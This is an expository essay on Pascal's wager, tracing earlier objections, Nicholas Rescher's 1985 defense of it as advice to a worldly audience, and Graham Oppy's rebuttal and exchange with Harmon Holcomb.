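# Rescher's Defense of Pascal's Wager and Oppy's Rebuttal

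## Pascal's argument and the objections it faced before 1985

Pascal's wager is an argument that one should bet on God, by trying to believe, because the possible reward is infinite and the stake is finite. Blaise Pascal set it out in a few dense pages of the *Pensées*, a collection of notes published in 1670, eight years after his death. In 1985 the philosopher Nicholas Rescher defended it as practical advice to a particular kind of person. Graham Oppy replied in 1991 that people who hold an argument's premises can be required to accept its conclusion even when the argument gives nobody a good reason to believe. Their dispute has since become relevant to arguments about the dangers of artificial intelligence, which people now compare with Pascal's bet.

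Unlike Anselm, Aquinas and Descartes, Pascal offered no proof that God exists. He wrote that we cannot know whether God exists, and argued that we should try to believe anyway. Philosophers distinguish theoretical reasoning about what is true, which is guided by evidence and argument, from practical reasoning about what to do, which is guided by the consequences of acting. The wager is an odd piece of practical reasoning because its goal is a belief, and most people expect theoretical reasoning to settle what they believe.

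The general idea of the wager is older than Pascal, whose contribution was to treat the choice as a calculation. James Franklin, in *Pascal's Wager and the Origins of Decision Theory*, traces the idea to Arnobius, a Christian writer of about 300 CE, who thought it more rational to believe whichever of two uncertain things carries some hope. In 1637 the Jesuit Antoine Sirmond weighed an hour's pleasure against an eternity of happiness. A year later William Chillingworth compared religion with spending a penny on a slim hope of a hundred thousand pounds.

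### A small bet in numbers

The calculation is easiest to see in a coin game from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal’s Wager*. You pay a dollar to play. If a fair coin lands heads you win $3, and if it lands tails you win nothing. After the entry price, heads leaves you $2 up and tails leaves you $1 down. Multiply each result by its probability and add:

(2 × ½) + (−1 × ½) = ½

The sum is the expected utility of playing. "Utility" means how much a person values an outcome, and the example assumes you value money at face value. Not playing has an expected utility of 0. Under standard decision theory, you should choose the act with the highest expected utility, so you should play. If the prize drops to $2, the sum is 0 and either choice is acceptable.

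A bet can be worth taking even if it will probably lose. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager about God* describes a lottery with 100 tickets at $1 each and a jackpot of $1,000. A ticket has a 99% chance of losing, yet its expected value is (999 × 1/100) + (−1 × 99/100), or $9. Pascal took this reasoning to its limit by considering an infinite prize.

### The "Infinite, nothing" fragment

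Ian Hacking, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, described Pascal's manuscript as two sheets covered on both sides with writing that runs in every direction. Commentators have had to work out how many arguments it contains, though the premises are clear enough.

Pascal argues that God either exists or does not, and that "Reason can decide nothing here." He compares the question to a coin landing at the far end of an infinite distance. An imagined opponent answers that the right course is not to bet at all. Pascal replies, "you must wager. It is not optional." Anyone who puts off the question lives without religion in the meantime, which Pascal counts as a bet against God.

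That leaves the gain and the loss. Pascal first says that a bettor who wins gains everything and a bettor who loses loses nothing. If so, one could ignore the odds. But the opponent worries that he may be staking too much, so Pascal starts again with a real stake, one life. If the chances are even, he says, one might stake a life to win two, and it would be foolish not to stake it to win three. (These are the two coin games above, with lives in place of dollars.) The actual prize is an eternity of happiness, while the stake is finite, so the chances no longer need to be even. Any chance of winning is enough, as long as the number of chances of losing is finite.

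Modern writers put this in a table. Let p be a person's credence that God exists, which is the probability they assign to that claim, and let f₁, f₂ and f₃ be finite numbers, whose exact values do not matter.

| | God exists (p) | God does not exist (1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | ∞ | f₁ |
| Wager against God | f₂ | f₃ |

Infinity times any positive real number is infinity, and so is infinity plus any real number. The two rows therefore come to:

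Wager for God: (p × ∞) + ((1 − p) × f₁) = ∞

Wager against God: (p × f₂) + ((1 − p) × f₃) = a finite number

The first row wins whether p is one half or one in a billion. To see how much work infinity does here, replace it with some large finite prize V. Wagering for God then has the higher expected utility only if

V > f₂ + ((1 − p)/p) × (f₃ − f₁)

If a religious life is worse than a secular one in a world without God, f₃ is larger than f₁, and the right-hand side grows as p shrinks. Any finite prize is therefore too small to justify the bet when the credence p is low enough, but an infinite prize justifies it at every positive real p.

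The argument has three premises: that the table is right, that one's credence in God should be above zero, and that one should do whatever has the highest expected utility. It does not work for a strict atheist, whose credence is exactly 0. By the usual convention 0 × ∞ is 0, so only f₁ and f₃ are left to compare, and the three premises do not settle which is larger. Pascal added that a believer becomes honest, humble and generous, and so gains in this life too. If that is true, f₁ is larger than f₃, and believing is the better choice even without the infinite reward. The calculation also does not cover infinitesimal credences, which are greater than zero but smaller than every positive real number, and which Oppy later used.

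Readers disagree about the value of f₂. Hacking takes the unbeliever's fate to be damnation, and in 1983 Michael Martin valued it at minus infinity, which would only make the second row worse.

### What it means to wager

Nobody can believe something just by deciding to. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if someone offered you $1,000 to believe that the sky is green, you could not honestly collect the money. Pascal saw this problem, and he has his opponent accept the reasoning but complain that he is made in such a way that he cannot believe.

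Pascal tells the unbeliever to stop looking for more proofs and curb his passions. He should begin as other converts did, by acting as if he believed, taking holy water and having masses said. Wagering for God therefore means taking steps toward belief for the rest of one's life. Pascal's blunt word for the effect on the mind is *abêtir*, literally to make someone a beast, which W. F. Trotter's translation softens to "deaden your acuteness."

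It is less certain how the practice works. Franklin argues that Pascal cannot have meant gradual self-deception. Pascal sided with the Jansenists, a strict Catholic movement, and held that faith is an undeserved gift of God, so a person can at most remove obstacles to it. But Pascal writes in the fragment that the holy water and the masses will "naturally make you believe." Much of the trouble people have had with the wager comes from reading that phrase literally.

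### The mercenary motive

In the twenty-fifth of his *Philosophical Letters* (1734), Voltaire went through Pascal's notes one at a time. He found the one on the wager "a trifle indecent and childish" because he thought talk of winnings and losses did not suit so serious a subject. As it stands, this objection is about taste and does not dispute Pascal's arithmetic.

Voltaire's other objections are stronger. He wrote that a person who doubts and wants to learn has not bet either way, so the bet is not forced. He also argued that wanting something to be true does not prove it. If Pascal promised him the whole world on the condition that Pascal was right, Voltaire would hope he was, but could not believe it without proof. Finally, drawing on Pascal's own theology, he asked what a doubter would gain by believing if God saves only one person in a million and nobody can do anything to be among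 them.

A one-in-a-million chance would not by itself trouble Pascal, since a millionth of an infinite expectation is still infinite. The second half of the complaint is the serious one. In *The Miracle of Theism* (1982), J. L. Mackie raised the possibility that God has already chosen whom he will reward, whatever they do, in which case betting on God does not improve anyone's chances.

William James, in *The Will to Believe* (1896), objected to the payoff rather than the bettor's character. He wrote that faith adopted after "such a mechanical calculation" would lack the inner soul of faith. He added that if we were in God's place, we would probably take particular pleasure in denying such believers their reward. If James is right about God, the ∞ in the top left of the table is wrong for the very people the argument persuades.

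### Belief without evidence

Evidentialism is the view that belief should rest only on evidence, never on the benefits of believing. Its best-known statement is the mathematician William Clifford's 1877 essay *The Ethics of Belief*. The essay opens with a shipowner about to send emigrants to sea in an old ship that has often needed repairs. He doubts that the ship is safe, but talks himself out of his doubts by reasoning that it has survived many voyages and that Providence will look after the families on board. He sincerely believes the ship is safe by the time it sails, but it sinks and he collects the insurance.

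Clifford holds the shipowner guilty of the deaths even though he sincerely believed the ship was safe, because the evidence available to the man gave him "no right to believe" it. He would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely, because his guilt depends on how he came by the belief, not on whether it was true. Clifford concludes from this case and others that "it is wrong always, everywhere, and for anyone, to believe anything upon insufficient evidence."

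Clifford blames the shipowner for knowingly working himself into a state of conviction, and Pascal advises the doubter to do the same. Clifford's objection applies even though the doubter gambles only with his own life, while the shipowner gambled with other people's. Clifford thought that no belief is a private matter, because each belief a person adopts on bad grounds makes that person more credulous, and people who do not care whether their own beliefs are true teach their neighbors to deceive them.

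Clifford wrote that we often have a duty to act on probabilities when the evidence does not yet justify belief, because acting and watching the results is how we get evidence. A follower of Clifford could therefore go to mass to find something out, but not with the aim of coming away convinced regardless of what he found.

A conflict between practical and theoretical reason underlies the objection. One can grant that practical reason favors whatever act has the highest expected utility and still hold that theoretical reason requires belief in proportion to the evidence. Pascal says that the bettor "must renounce reason." According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is not obvious that practical reason should prevail when the two conflict.

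### Many gods

The third complaint, the many-gods objection, is that other possible gods offer the same reward on different terms, so the wager does not favor any one of them. Denis Diderot, the eighteenth-century encyclopedist, wrote, "An Imam could reason just as well this way." In a 1976 passage that Franklin quotes, Antony Flew wrote that the argument's "central and fatal weakness" is that Pascal has to assume only two betting options.

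In *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager*, Craig Duncan splits the column "God exists" in two, one for a god who saves only Christians and one for a god who saves only Muslims, and gives each a positive credence. Christianity and Islam then both have infinite expected utility, so the calculation gives no reason to prefer one to the other. It still favors both over unbelief, which has finite expected utility.

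The unbeliever can respond to the wager by appealing to a possible third god, one who saves only people who did not believe. Duncan finds this idea in Mackie and Martin, and reports that it goes back at least to Leslie Stephen in 1898. The unbeliever need not think that such a god exists, since any credence above zero is enough for the response to work.

| | A god saves only Christians | A god saves only Muslims | A god saves only unbelievers | No god | Expected utility |
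|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose Christianity | ∞ | finite | finite | finite | ∞ |
| Choose Islam | finite | ∞ | finite | finite | ∞ |
| Choose neither | finite | finite | ∞ | finite | ∞ |

All three rows tie, even for someone who thinks the first god is a thousand times more likely than the third, because any positive real number times ∞ is ∞. Pascal relied on the same rule when he said that the size of p does not matter.

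There are many candidate gods. Mackie pointed out that the one church that saves might be that of the Anabaptists, the Mormons or the worshippers of Odin. Cargile (1966), in *Pascal's Wager*, went beyond actual religions. He suggested considering, for every real number x, a god who likes contemplating x more than any other activity, which gives as many gods as there are real numbers. Nobody worships them, but the objection requires only that a person who gives Pascal's God a positive credence on no evidence has no good ground for giving these gods zero credence.

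James had made up a rival of his own, but he drew a different lesson from it. He imagined a letter from the Mahdi, the redeemer whom many Muslims expect, offering infinite happiness to everyone who acknowledges him and asking only a finite sacrifice. The logic is Pascal's, but it would not have moved anyone in James's American audience. James's explanation was that the hypothesis was dead for them. Later writers took from him the idea of a "live option", a hypothesis that a given person can take seriously as a candidate for belief. James himself called this a live hypothesis and used "living option" for a choice between two of them. He measured liveness by willingness to act and insisted that it depends on the thinker as well as the hypothesis, so the Mahdi's claim was alive in Arabia even though it was dead in New England.

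James called an option genuine when it is living, forced (there is no third course) and momentous (the chance will not come again). Pascal had argued that his bet was forced and that everything was at stake. James denied that it was living, at least for Protestants, to whom masses and holy water seemed "foregone impossibilities." He thought the same argument was "a regular clincher" for someone who already leaned toward them.

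## Rescher's 1985 defense: practical advice for a particular audience

In *Pascal's Wager: A Study of Practical Reasoning in Philosophical Theology* (1985), Nicholas Rescher (1928–2024) argued that Pascal was advising a much narrower group than all rational people, and that for this group the advice was good. He thought that most critics of the wager had mistaken its purpose. They took Pascal to be offering every rational person a reason to believe in God, and then pointed to rational people it did not persuade.

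In *On Rescher On Pascal's Wager*, Oppy quotes Rescher's book at length before attacking it. He also notes that G. Brown published a defense of the wager in the same year as the book, and that C. D. Kay's 1987 review of the book was sympathetic. Cornel West (1986), in *Review of Nicholas Rescher, Pascal's Wager*, praised Rescher for taking Pascal seriously as a philosopher but had one large complaint.

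### From proof to practice

According to Oppy, Rescher begins his defense by stressing that Pascal thought theoretical reason "utterly impotent" to settle whether God exists. Pascal shared the Renaissance skeptics' view that human inquiry cannot supply the knowledge a defender of Christianity would need. That leaves the question of what to do, which belongs to practical reason.

West considered this shift the main thesis of the book. Rescher's Pascal tries to justify trust and hope in God rather than demonstrate facts about him, which is closer to defending a practice than to checking scientific data. West quotes Rescher's summary of the psychology: "despair brings no benefits and hope exacts few penalties." On this reading, Pascal is a moderate skeptic who still reasons, but prudentially, and West sees him as a forerunner of Kant and William James. Unlike Pascal, who looked for the benefits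 of faith in the next life, James looked for them in this one. According to West, Rescher rejected James's more extravagant claims and regarded Kant as Pascal's legitimate heir.

### The man of the world

Rescher's intended audience is *l'homme moyen sensuel*, the ordinary, self-centered "man of the world." In a passage that Oppy quotes, Rescher calls him a "glib worldly cynic" and places him among the freethinkers Pascal knew before his conversion. West describes the audience a little differently, as nominal Christians of "slack religiosity" whom Pascal hoped to bring back. This difference matters for the many-gods objection because a lapsed Catholic, unlike a detached cynic, has an obvious religion to return to.

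This reading has some historical support. Grumball (2013), in the thesis *Pascal's Wager*, thinks Pascal was writing with three friends in mind: the Duc de Roannez, the Chevalier de Méré and a gambler named Mitton. Méré had been losing money to Mitton by betting that he could roll a double six in 24 throws of two dice, and he asked Pascal why. Pascal worked out that the bet was slightly unfavorable with 24 throws and would have been slightly favorable with 25. Men like these already agreed that one should weigh a stake against the odds. Franklin also cites a note in the first edition of the *Pensées*, which says that the chapter "addresses only a certain kind of person" and argues from that person's own principles. The editors wrote the note, not Pascal, but it shows that Rescher did not invent the restricted audience to defend the wager.

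By Oppy's account, Rescher's ideal listener gives the Christian God a probability above zero, holds standard views about what that God is like, and always decides by expected utility. Rescher claims that anyone who meets all three conditions ought to accept the conclusion. Rescher himself lists six kinds of people on whom the argument will not work. The last column below gives the reason in each case, derived from the payoffs in the original wager.

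| Who | What they hold | What happens to the calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Convinced atheists | The probability that God exists is zero | The reward drops out, since 0 × ∞ is 0 |
| Out-and-out hedonists | Only the pleasure of the moment counts | The infinite reward is worth nothing to them, so only the cost of betting remains |
| All-trusting disbelievers | If God existed, he would forgive everyone | Both bets pay ∞, so they tie |
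| Radical skeptics | Knowledge and reasonable conviction are impossible | They have no reasonable value to enter for p |
| Non-calculating skeptics | They will not make this kind of self-interested calculation | They never apply the rule of maximizing expected utility |
| Non-Christian theists, such as Zoroastrians | Belief brings quite different rewards | They start from a different table |

Rescher does not count any of this against the argument. Directions to the station are no worse for being useless to people who want to stay at home. But the list does a lot of work for him. It turns many of the wager's traditional critics into people Pascal was not talking to, which is a satisfying answer only if a reasonable person could still be left in the audience. (Oppy's main charge is that the premises conflict, so a reasonable person could not hold them all.)

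The third group is also harder to exclude than it seems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Rescher entertains the possibility of a God who also gives infinite happiness to those who bet against him. If a man of the world gives this possibility any positive real chance, however small, both bets have infinite expected utility and tie. Rescher therefore has to exclude everyone who has the slightest hope of a general pardon, and quite a few of the lapsed Catholics of Paris probably had such a hope.

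### The odds rule

For people still in the audience, Rescher gives a simple test of when a gamble is worth taking. Oppy quotes it from pages 16 and 17 of the book:

chance of winning / chance of losing > cost of stake / size of prize

Suppose a man gives God's existence a probability of 1/1000 and values what he would give up for a religious life at 10 units. His chance of losing is 999/1000, so the left side is 1/999. If the prize is V, the right side is 10/V, and the bet is worth taking only if V is more than 9,990. At 9,990 he breaks even, because the expected gain is 9,990 × 1/1000, or 9.99, and the expected loss is 10 × 999/1000, also 9.99. If he lowers the probability to one in a million, the prize has to exceed 9,999,990.

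If the prize is infinite, the right side of the rule is zero, so any positive real p is enough, as in Pascal's own calculation. Rescher concludes that once the probability is above zero, its size is "quite irrelevant", and that it need not even have a definite and stable value.

This is an advantage with the audience he describes. A worldly cynic may have no idea whether his credence in God is one in ten or one in ten thousand, and may find the question silly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists a separate objection, that a person might rationally not assign any probability to God's existence. Rescher can accept a good deal of vagueness, but he still needs the person to rule out zero.

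The same encyclopedia lists Rescher, along with Mackie and Hacking, among authors "otherwise critical of the Wager" who concede that it is valid. Oppy, however, treats him as the wager's defender. The two descriptions are compatible because Rescher held that the conclusion follows from the premises but that many people do not accept them.

Even the argument's validity is now in dispute. Anthony Duff in 1986 and Alan Hájek in 2003 pointed out that other strategies also have infinite expected utility. One is to toss a coin and bet on God only if it lands heads. Half of infinity is infinity, so this strategy has the same expected utility as betting on God outright, and the rule of maximizing expected utility gives no reason to prefer either. Choosing the audience carefully does not solve this problem, because it arises even for people who accept all of Rescher's premises.

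### Selfish motives

Neither Oppy nor West reports a direct reply from Rescher to the complaint that the wager is mercenary, but his account of the audience is relevant. The man of the world is already self-interested, and people who refuse to make self-interested calculations are among those the argument does not affect. Because it is natural to talk to gamblers about gambling, this account also partly answers Voltaire's complaint that talk of winnings does not suit the subject.

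Rescher's defense does not help with James's suggestion that God might refuse to reward selfish believers, since they are the people Rescher says Pascal was addressing. Franklin replies to critics of the wager's moral tone that a person's motives for accepting a conclusion do not affect whether the argument is valid. He is right about validity, but James was questioning a premise, the infinite reward.

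Oppy, a critic of the wager, gives a better answer in a later paper, *Pascal's Wager Is A Possible Bet (But Not A Very Good One)* (1996), where he calls the objection "misconceived". Even if God does not reward belief that rests on venal motives, those motives are supposed only to start a person down a path that ends in a state God would reward, and to disappear along the way. Similarly, many people take up an instrument to please their parents and end up loving music.

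This fits Pascal's advice about holy water and masses. It assumes that the practice can change a person's motives and that God will not hold his original motives against him. But the man of the world need not be sure of either. If he gives the whole sequence any positive real probability, the infinite prize makes the expected value of wagering infinite.

### Belief and the evidence

Clifford objected that nobody should believe anything on insufficient evidence. As West presents him, Rescher answers that weighing evidence is only one way of being rational. Faith can also have rational grounds that are practical, and Pascal turns to these because the evidence cannot produce a convincing conclusion about God.

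West thinks the major problem with both Pascal's project and Rescher's treatment of it is that they assume evidential reasoning leaves God's existence "up in the air". He does not believe that anyone can make a persuasive rational case that God does not exist. But he holds that the problem of evil, the difficulty of reconciling the world's suffering with a good and all-powerful God, makes God's existence improbable.

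This criticism hardly affects the arithmetic. If reflecting on evil lowers a man's credence in God from one half to one in a thousand, an infinite prize still gives the wager infinite expected value. But the criticism weakens the reason for turning to practical considerations in the first place. Someone who works himself into belief when the evidence favors neither side is at least not contradicting it, but if the evidence counts against God, he is in much the same position as Clifford's shipowner. A defender of the wager could claim only that the evidence does not reduce the probability to zero. That would save the calculation but would not answer Clifford's objection.

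West also doubts that practical reasoning about God is a distinct kind of rationality, and sees it as closer to a defense of one religious tradition. Anyone who shares that suspicion will want to know why Rescher's man of the world considers only one religion.

### Real possibilities and other gods

Rescher's reply to the many-gods objection relies on the phrase "real possibility". In the passages Oppy quotes, Rescher writes that Pascal is addressing people who see the Christian God as a real possibility and are prepared to give it a nonzero probability (page 35). Later he writes that everything depends on what we are "(responsibly) prepared to deem to be real possibilities" (page 93). The person making the bet gives a probability of zero to any god they don't consider a real possibility, and leaves that god out of the decision table.

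The idea resembles James's live option, but the phrase "live options" is Oppy's and does not appear in any passage he quotes from Rescher. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also treats the two separately, discussing James under genuine options and Rescher under relativism. James looked to a person's willingness to act, whereas Rescher asks what probability the person is *responsibly* prepared to assign, and "responsibly" adds a standard that the person can fail to meet.

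The exclusion also has to be total. If the man of the world gives a god who saves only Muslims even one chance in a trillion, Christianity and Islam tie again. Rescher's rule was convenient because the size of a positive probability does not matter, but that is equally true for every rival.

The rule is most plausible for gods whom philosophers have made up, such as Cargile's gods who enjoy contemplating particular numbers. Franklin defends excluding them by comparing the wager with other serious decisions. It is logically possible that there is an elephant in the next room, but nobody should change their plans because of it. A criminal court can convict even though someone could invent a story on which the accused is innocent. Committees that manage risks at nuclear power plants do not give up on precautions because endlessly many catastrophes are conceivable. In Franklin's view, the probabilities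 in a decision belong to the person deciding but must also be grounded in that person's evidence, so a bare possibility with nothing in its favor can and should get a probability of zero.

These comparisons are less helpful than they look because the stakes in all of them are finite. A court can ignore a one-in-a-billion chance of innocence without claiming that the chance is zero, but Pascal's bettor cannot ignore any positive real probability, because the prize is infinite. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, citing Roy Sorensen, similarly says that it seems irrational to dismiss an option you admit is possible, however unlikely, when the stakes are high enough.

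Actual religions are a harder test for this defense. Paul Saka, who wrote that encyclopedia entry, describes Rescher and Franklin as holding that the wager is sound relative to Pascal's contemporaries, for whom Catholicism and agnosticism were the only possibilities. He replies that educated Frenchmen of the 1600s knew about Islam from the Crusades, Greek and Roman paganism from the Renaissance, the religions of the Americas from the voyages of the 1500s, and Protestantism from several wars. To say that they were right to reject all of these without consideration, he writes, "appears to endorse rank prejudice." Saka also rejects Rescher's defense, along with several others, in *Pascal's Wager and the Many Gods Objection* (2001).

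Franklin can answer that knowing about a religion is different from giving it a positive probability, and he holds that the men Pascal addressed gave one only to Catholicism and atheism. That may describe their psychology correctly. But Rescher's word was "responsibly", and it is hard to see how they could have done this responsibly by Franklin's own standard. Franklin argues that a modern atheist should not give God a probability of zero, because "non-zero" is a very low bar and knowing that intelligent people still debate the arguments for God ought to be enough to clear it. By the same reasoning, a Parisian in 1660 who knew that Islam had learned defenders would seem to have had enough reason to give Islam a non-zero probability.

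Franklin also concedes that Pascal left out an option from inside the Catholic Church. Some Jesuits held that good works done with a good intention might be enough for salvation, even for someone who had bet against God. On that view, the man who declines the wager also has a chance at the infinite reward, so the bets tie. Pascal had ridiculed the Jesuits for their laxity, but Franklin says that not everyone in 1660 agreed with him, or should have. The Jesuit option is more awkward for Rescher than Islam is, because his man of the world could hardly dismiss a large part of the church he was being invited back to as foreign or exotic.

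Some defenders of the exclusion appeal to loyalty. A person with deep roots in a religious community may find conversion to another faith unthinkable, and may be blameless or even admirable for refusing to consider it. This defense suits West's lapsed Christian better than Rescher's cynic, who has few such loyalties. It also makes a Jewish or Muslim wager as good as the Christian one, so the same reasoning leads different people to different religions. Rescher could perhaps accept that, since he never claimed that Pascal was addressing everyone. But the calculation requires giving other religions a probability of zero, and being blameless for not considering a religion isn't grounds for doing that.

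A defender could instead include the rivals in the decision table and find a way to break the ties. George Schlesinger proposed that when several bets have infinite expected utility, one should choose the bet most likely to win. Franklin finds this reasonable, and also suggests replacing the infinite reward with an enormous finite one, which he calls HUGE. In an illustrative table for a modern Westerner, he gives the religion of the person's parents a probability of 0.1 and Mormonism a probability of 0.005, with a reward of HUGE for each. The parents' religion then has twenty times the expected reward of Mormonism, so the defender can favor it without giving Mormonism a probability of zero.

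This repair makes the size of the probability matter again. By Rescher's odds rule, a stake of 10 needs a prize above 90 if the probability is 0.1, but above 1,990 if it is 0.005. A person who makes the repair therefore has to think about which religions are more likely to be true. Franklin accepts this, and thinks that a modern person who takes the wager seriously would probably begin a serious investigation of religion in general rather than start going to mass.

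## Oppy's rebuttal and the exchange with Holcomb, 1991 to 1996

Oppy set out to defend the traditional view that the wager is "almost entirely worthless" as theology. Oppy's paper appeared in 1991, in volume 30, issue 3 of the *International Journal for Philosophy of Religion*, though online copies carry the date 1990 and later writers often cite it that way. He mostly left Rescher's account of Pascal's audience alone. What he doubted was that a sensible member of that audience could go on believing everything the argument needs, which by his count is five things:

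1. Betting on God pays an infinite reward if God exists.
2. The probability that God exists is finite (by which Oppy means a positive real number, neither zero nor infinitesimal).
3. There are only two options, a universe with the traditional Christian God and a universe with no gods at all.
4. One should always act to maximize expected utility.
5. No theoretical considerations can settle whether God exists.

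Oppy states each of these as something it is reasonable to suppose, whereas Rescher needed only that his man of the world does suppose it. The calculation uses only the first four. The fifth is Pascal's reason for turning from proofs to bets, and it causes most of the problems.

### Infinitesimal credences

Rescher wrote as if a person's credence that God exists were either zero or a positive real number. Oppy pointed out that a person could think God's existence possible and still give it only an infinitesimal credence.

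To see what happens then, we can use the hyperreal numbers, which let us multiply the infinite by the infinitesimal. They include infinite numbers such as H and infinitesimals such as 1/H, and ordinary arithmetic applies to all of them. Let the prize be H and the stake B be 5 units, paid whether or not God exists. The bet is worth pH − B, and declining it is worth 0.

| Credence p | Value of the bet, pH − 5 |
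|---|---|
| 1/1000 | H/1000 − 5, which is infinite |
| 1/√H | √H − 5, which is infinite |
| 10/H | 5 |
| 1/H | −4 |

Someone whose credence is 1/H should decline the bet, because it is worth taking only if p is greater than 5/H. This is Rescher's odds rule with an infinitesimal on the right-hand side instead of zero.

The second row shows that the bet can be worth taking even when the credence is infinitesimal. Hájek (2003), in *Waging War on Pascal's Wager*, makes the same point with a related system, the surreal numbers. He also describes a version of the wager in which any infinitesimal credence is enough. This version gives each outcome an earthly value and a heavenly value, and compares the earthly values only when the heavenly ones tie. Oppy's correction therefore assumes that salvation and the stake can be measured on a single scale.

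Oppy admits that infinitesimals are "somewhat dubious entities" and says that measure theory, the mathematics of probability over infinitely many options, would work just as well. An idealized dart thrown at a line has probability zero of hitting any given point, yet it hits some point. A person could likewise consider God's existence possible but give it probability zero, and the infinite prize would then add nothing to the expected value of the wager.

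This may affect few people, if any. Hájek thinks it plausible that no human being has an infinitesimal credence in God. He also credits Pascal with excluding such credences by requiring a finite number of chances of loss. Wenmackers (2018), in *Do Infinitesimal Probabilities Neutralize the Infinite Utility in Pascal's Wager?*, agrees that Pascal anticipated and rejected them, but finds Pascal's reasons unclear.

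### Two ways for an argument to succeed

Rescher could add cautious skeptics with infinitesimal credences to his list of people on whom the argument does not work. Oppy considers this reply and rejects it because he thinks choosing the audience cannot rescue the argument.

If the man of the world discovers that his beliefs commit him to betting on God, he can either place the bet or conclude that one of those beliefs was mistaken. Oppy gives a parallel case of someone who believes that morality has no objective foundation without God, that morality does have an objective foundation, and that it is quite unclear whether God exists. The first two beliefs entail that God exists. But if this person has good grounds for being unsure about God and weak grounds for the claims about morality, it is sensible to give up one of those claims.

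Oppy therefore separates two senses in which the wager might succeed. It might show that anyone who accepts its premises is committed to its conclusion, or that believing in God is the most reasonable response for such a person overall. He grants that it may succeed in the first sense, at least for people with positive real credences, but thinks this shows very little, because any valid argument for believing in God does the same. For example, a man who is sure that his grandmother was never wrong, and that she told him to bet on God, is also committed to betting on God.

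Rescher could fairly answer that every argument has to start from something its audience accepts. The distinction alone does not refute him, since people can reasonably hold premises they cannot prove. Oppy still has to show that holding these premises together is unreasonable.

### A god for every number

Oppy argues that if theoretical reason can decide nothing about God, it cannot narrow the options to two. God might favor agnostics because they matched their beliefs to the evidence and did not manipulate their own minds for gain. A committee of gods with different standards might take turns deciding who is saved. To show that the possibilities are infinite, Oppy invents four families of gods, each with one member for every natural number n. The last column shows what each would mean for a person alive today.

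| Family | Who gets the infinite reward | Consequence for a person alive today |
|---|---|---|
| Sₙ | People who live exactly n years, rounded down | Believers and unbelievers both have a chance, unless they are already older than n |
| Tₙ | The first n people to die | If n is small, the places are all taken |
| Uₙ | Everyone except the first n people to die | If n is small, the reward is already certain |
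| Wₙ | People who believe in exactly n gods, in a world that has n | If n is 2, Christians lose |

U₁ alone ruins the calculation. It rewards everyone except the first person who ever died, so a positive real credence in U₁ gives every living person infinite expected utility whether or not they bet on God.

Most of these gods are not wholly good, but Oppy sees no reason why that should make them less likely to exist. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lycan and Schlesinger offered a reason in 1989. They argued that an absolutely perfect God is the simplest hypothesis, and that we should prefer it for the same reason that scientists prefer the simplest theory that fits their data. But a bettor who accepts their argument is using theoretical reason to compare hypotheses about God, and Rescher's Pascal called theoretical reason "utterly impotent" on that subject.

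Oppy's central charge is that the man of the world is supposed to be so skeptical that he gives up on evidence about God, yet confident enough to reject every god but one. In his online copy, Oppy credits an anonymous reviewer with observing that he need not show that the evidence for all these gods is equal. Someone who thinks reason is powerless here has no good ground for ranking them.

The charge is weaker against a more moderate skeptic, who can consistently think that the evidence about God is inconclusive but favors the Christian God over U₁. But the two still tie unless the skeptic gives U₁ a credence of zero or finds a way to break ties.

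Pasternack (2012), in *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager: A Decision Theoretic Response*, tries to exclude the invented gods without appealing to evidence or religious tradition. He argues that a god must always treat the same choice in the same way, since otherwise nobody could fill in the decision table. That might rule out the committee, although a bettor could assign each member a probability of being on duty. He also suggests, following Kant, that practical reason must presuppose a just universe, which would rule out gods with petty requirements. But it would not rule out the god who rewards honest doubters, because that requirement is not petty.

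Oppy ends with a moral complaint. The wager can serve as a tool of conversion with any audience that does not notice its defects, so a cynic who knows them could still use it on people who are "not terribly bright". Oppy calls this irresponsible and immoral for anyone who cares what it is most rational for others to believe. Clifford had blamed people for talking themselves into belief, and Oppy extends the blame to those who talk others into it. His complaint does not apply to someone who sincerely thinks the premises are reasonable, so it depends on his other arguments against the wager.

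### Does the number of gods force the credence down?

Oppy concludes from the infinite range of gods that the man of the world should give each one at most an infinitesimal credence, but this does not follow from their number alone.

Suppose each god excludes the others and gets the same positive real credence, say one in a million. A million and one gods would then bring the total above 1, the maximum that probability allows. However small the shared credence, a large enough finite number of gods would do the same. But infinitely many gods can each get a positive real credence if the credences are unequal. For example, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on add up to 1/2, which leaves 1/2 for there being no god. Oppy therefore needs the man to give equal credence to infinitely many gods, including the Christian one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* includes this condition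 in its version of the argument.

The many-gods objection does not depend on infinitesimals, though. Suppose the man's credence is 1/4 in the Christian God and 1/8 in a god who saves only unbelievers. Both bets have infinite expected utility, so they tie. If he instead spreads his credence equally over infinitely many gods, the expected payoff of betting on any one of them may no longer match what he stakes. He is not required to bet on the Christian God in either case.

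### Holcomb and the charge of "logicism"

In *To bet the impossible bet* (1994), Harmon Holcomb III accused Oppy of "logicism", which means judging an argument only by the norms of logic and ignoring how people make decisions. He argued that particular people choose among the options they actually envisage, and that neither believers nor unbelievers take Oppy's invented gods seriously. This resembles Rescher's appeal to real possibilities, but Holcomb did not defend the wager. He wrote that it would work if it were a possible bet, but he thought it was impossible because the bettor bets *by* believing and also bets *on* believing.

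In *Pascal's Wager Is A Possible Bet (But Not A Very Good One)*, Oppy uses a two-horse race to answer the point about betting. Someone offered a reward for correctly predicting the winner bets by making a prediction, but the bet is on the horse. Likewise, a person who believes in God bets on God's existence, not on their own belief.

Oppy replies to the charge of logicism that decision theory is already a theory of practical decisions by particular people, but that it needs probabilities, which come from theoretical reason. If theoretical reason contributes nothing on the question of God, no number between 0 and 1 is more reasonable than any other, and the bettor has no value to use for p. One might object that the choice hardly matters because nearly every number in that range favors belief. Oppy answers that if theoretical reason contributes nothing, it also gives no grounds for treating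 every number as equally good.

I think he is right about this, but it damages his own earlier argument.

If reason's inability to settle the question does not make all numbers equally good, it does not make all gods equally probable either, so the step to infinitesimal probabilities loses its support.

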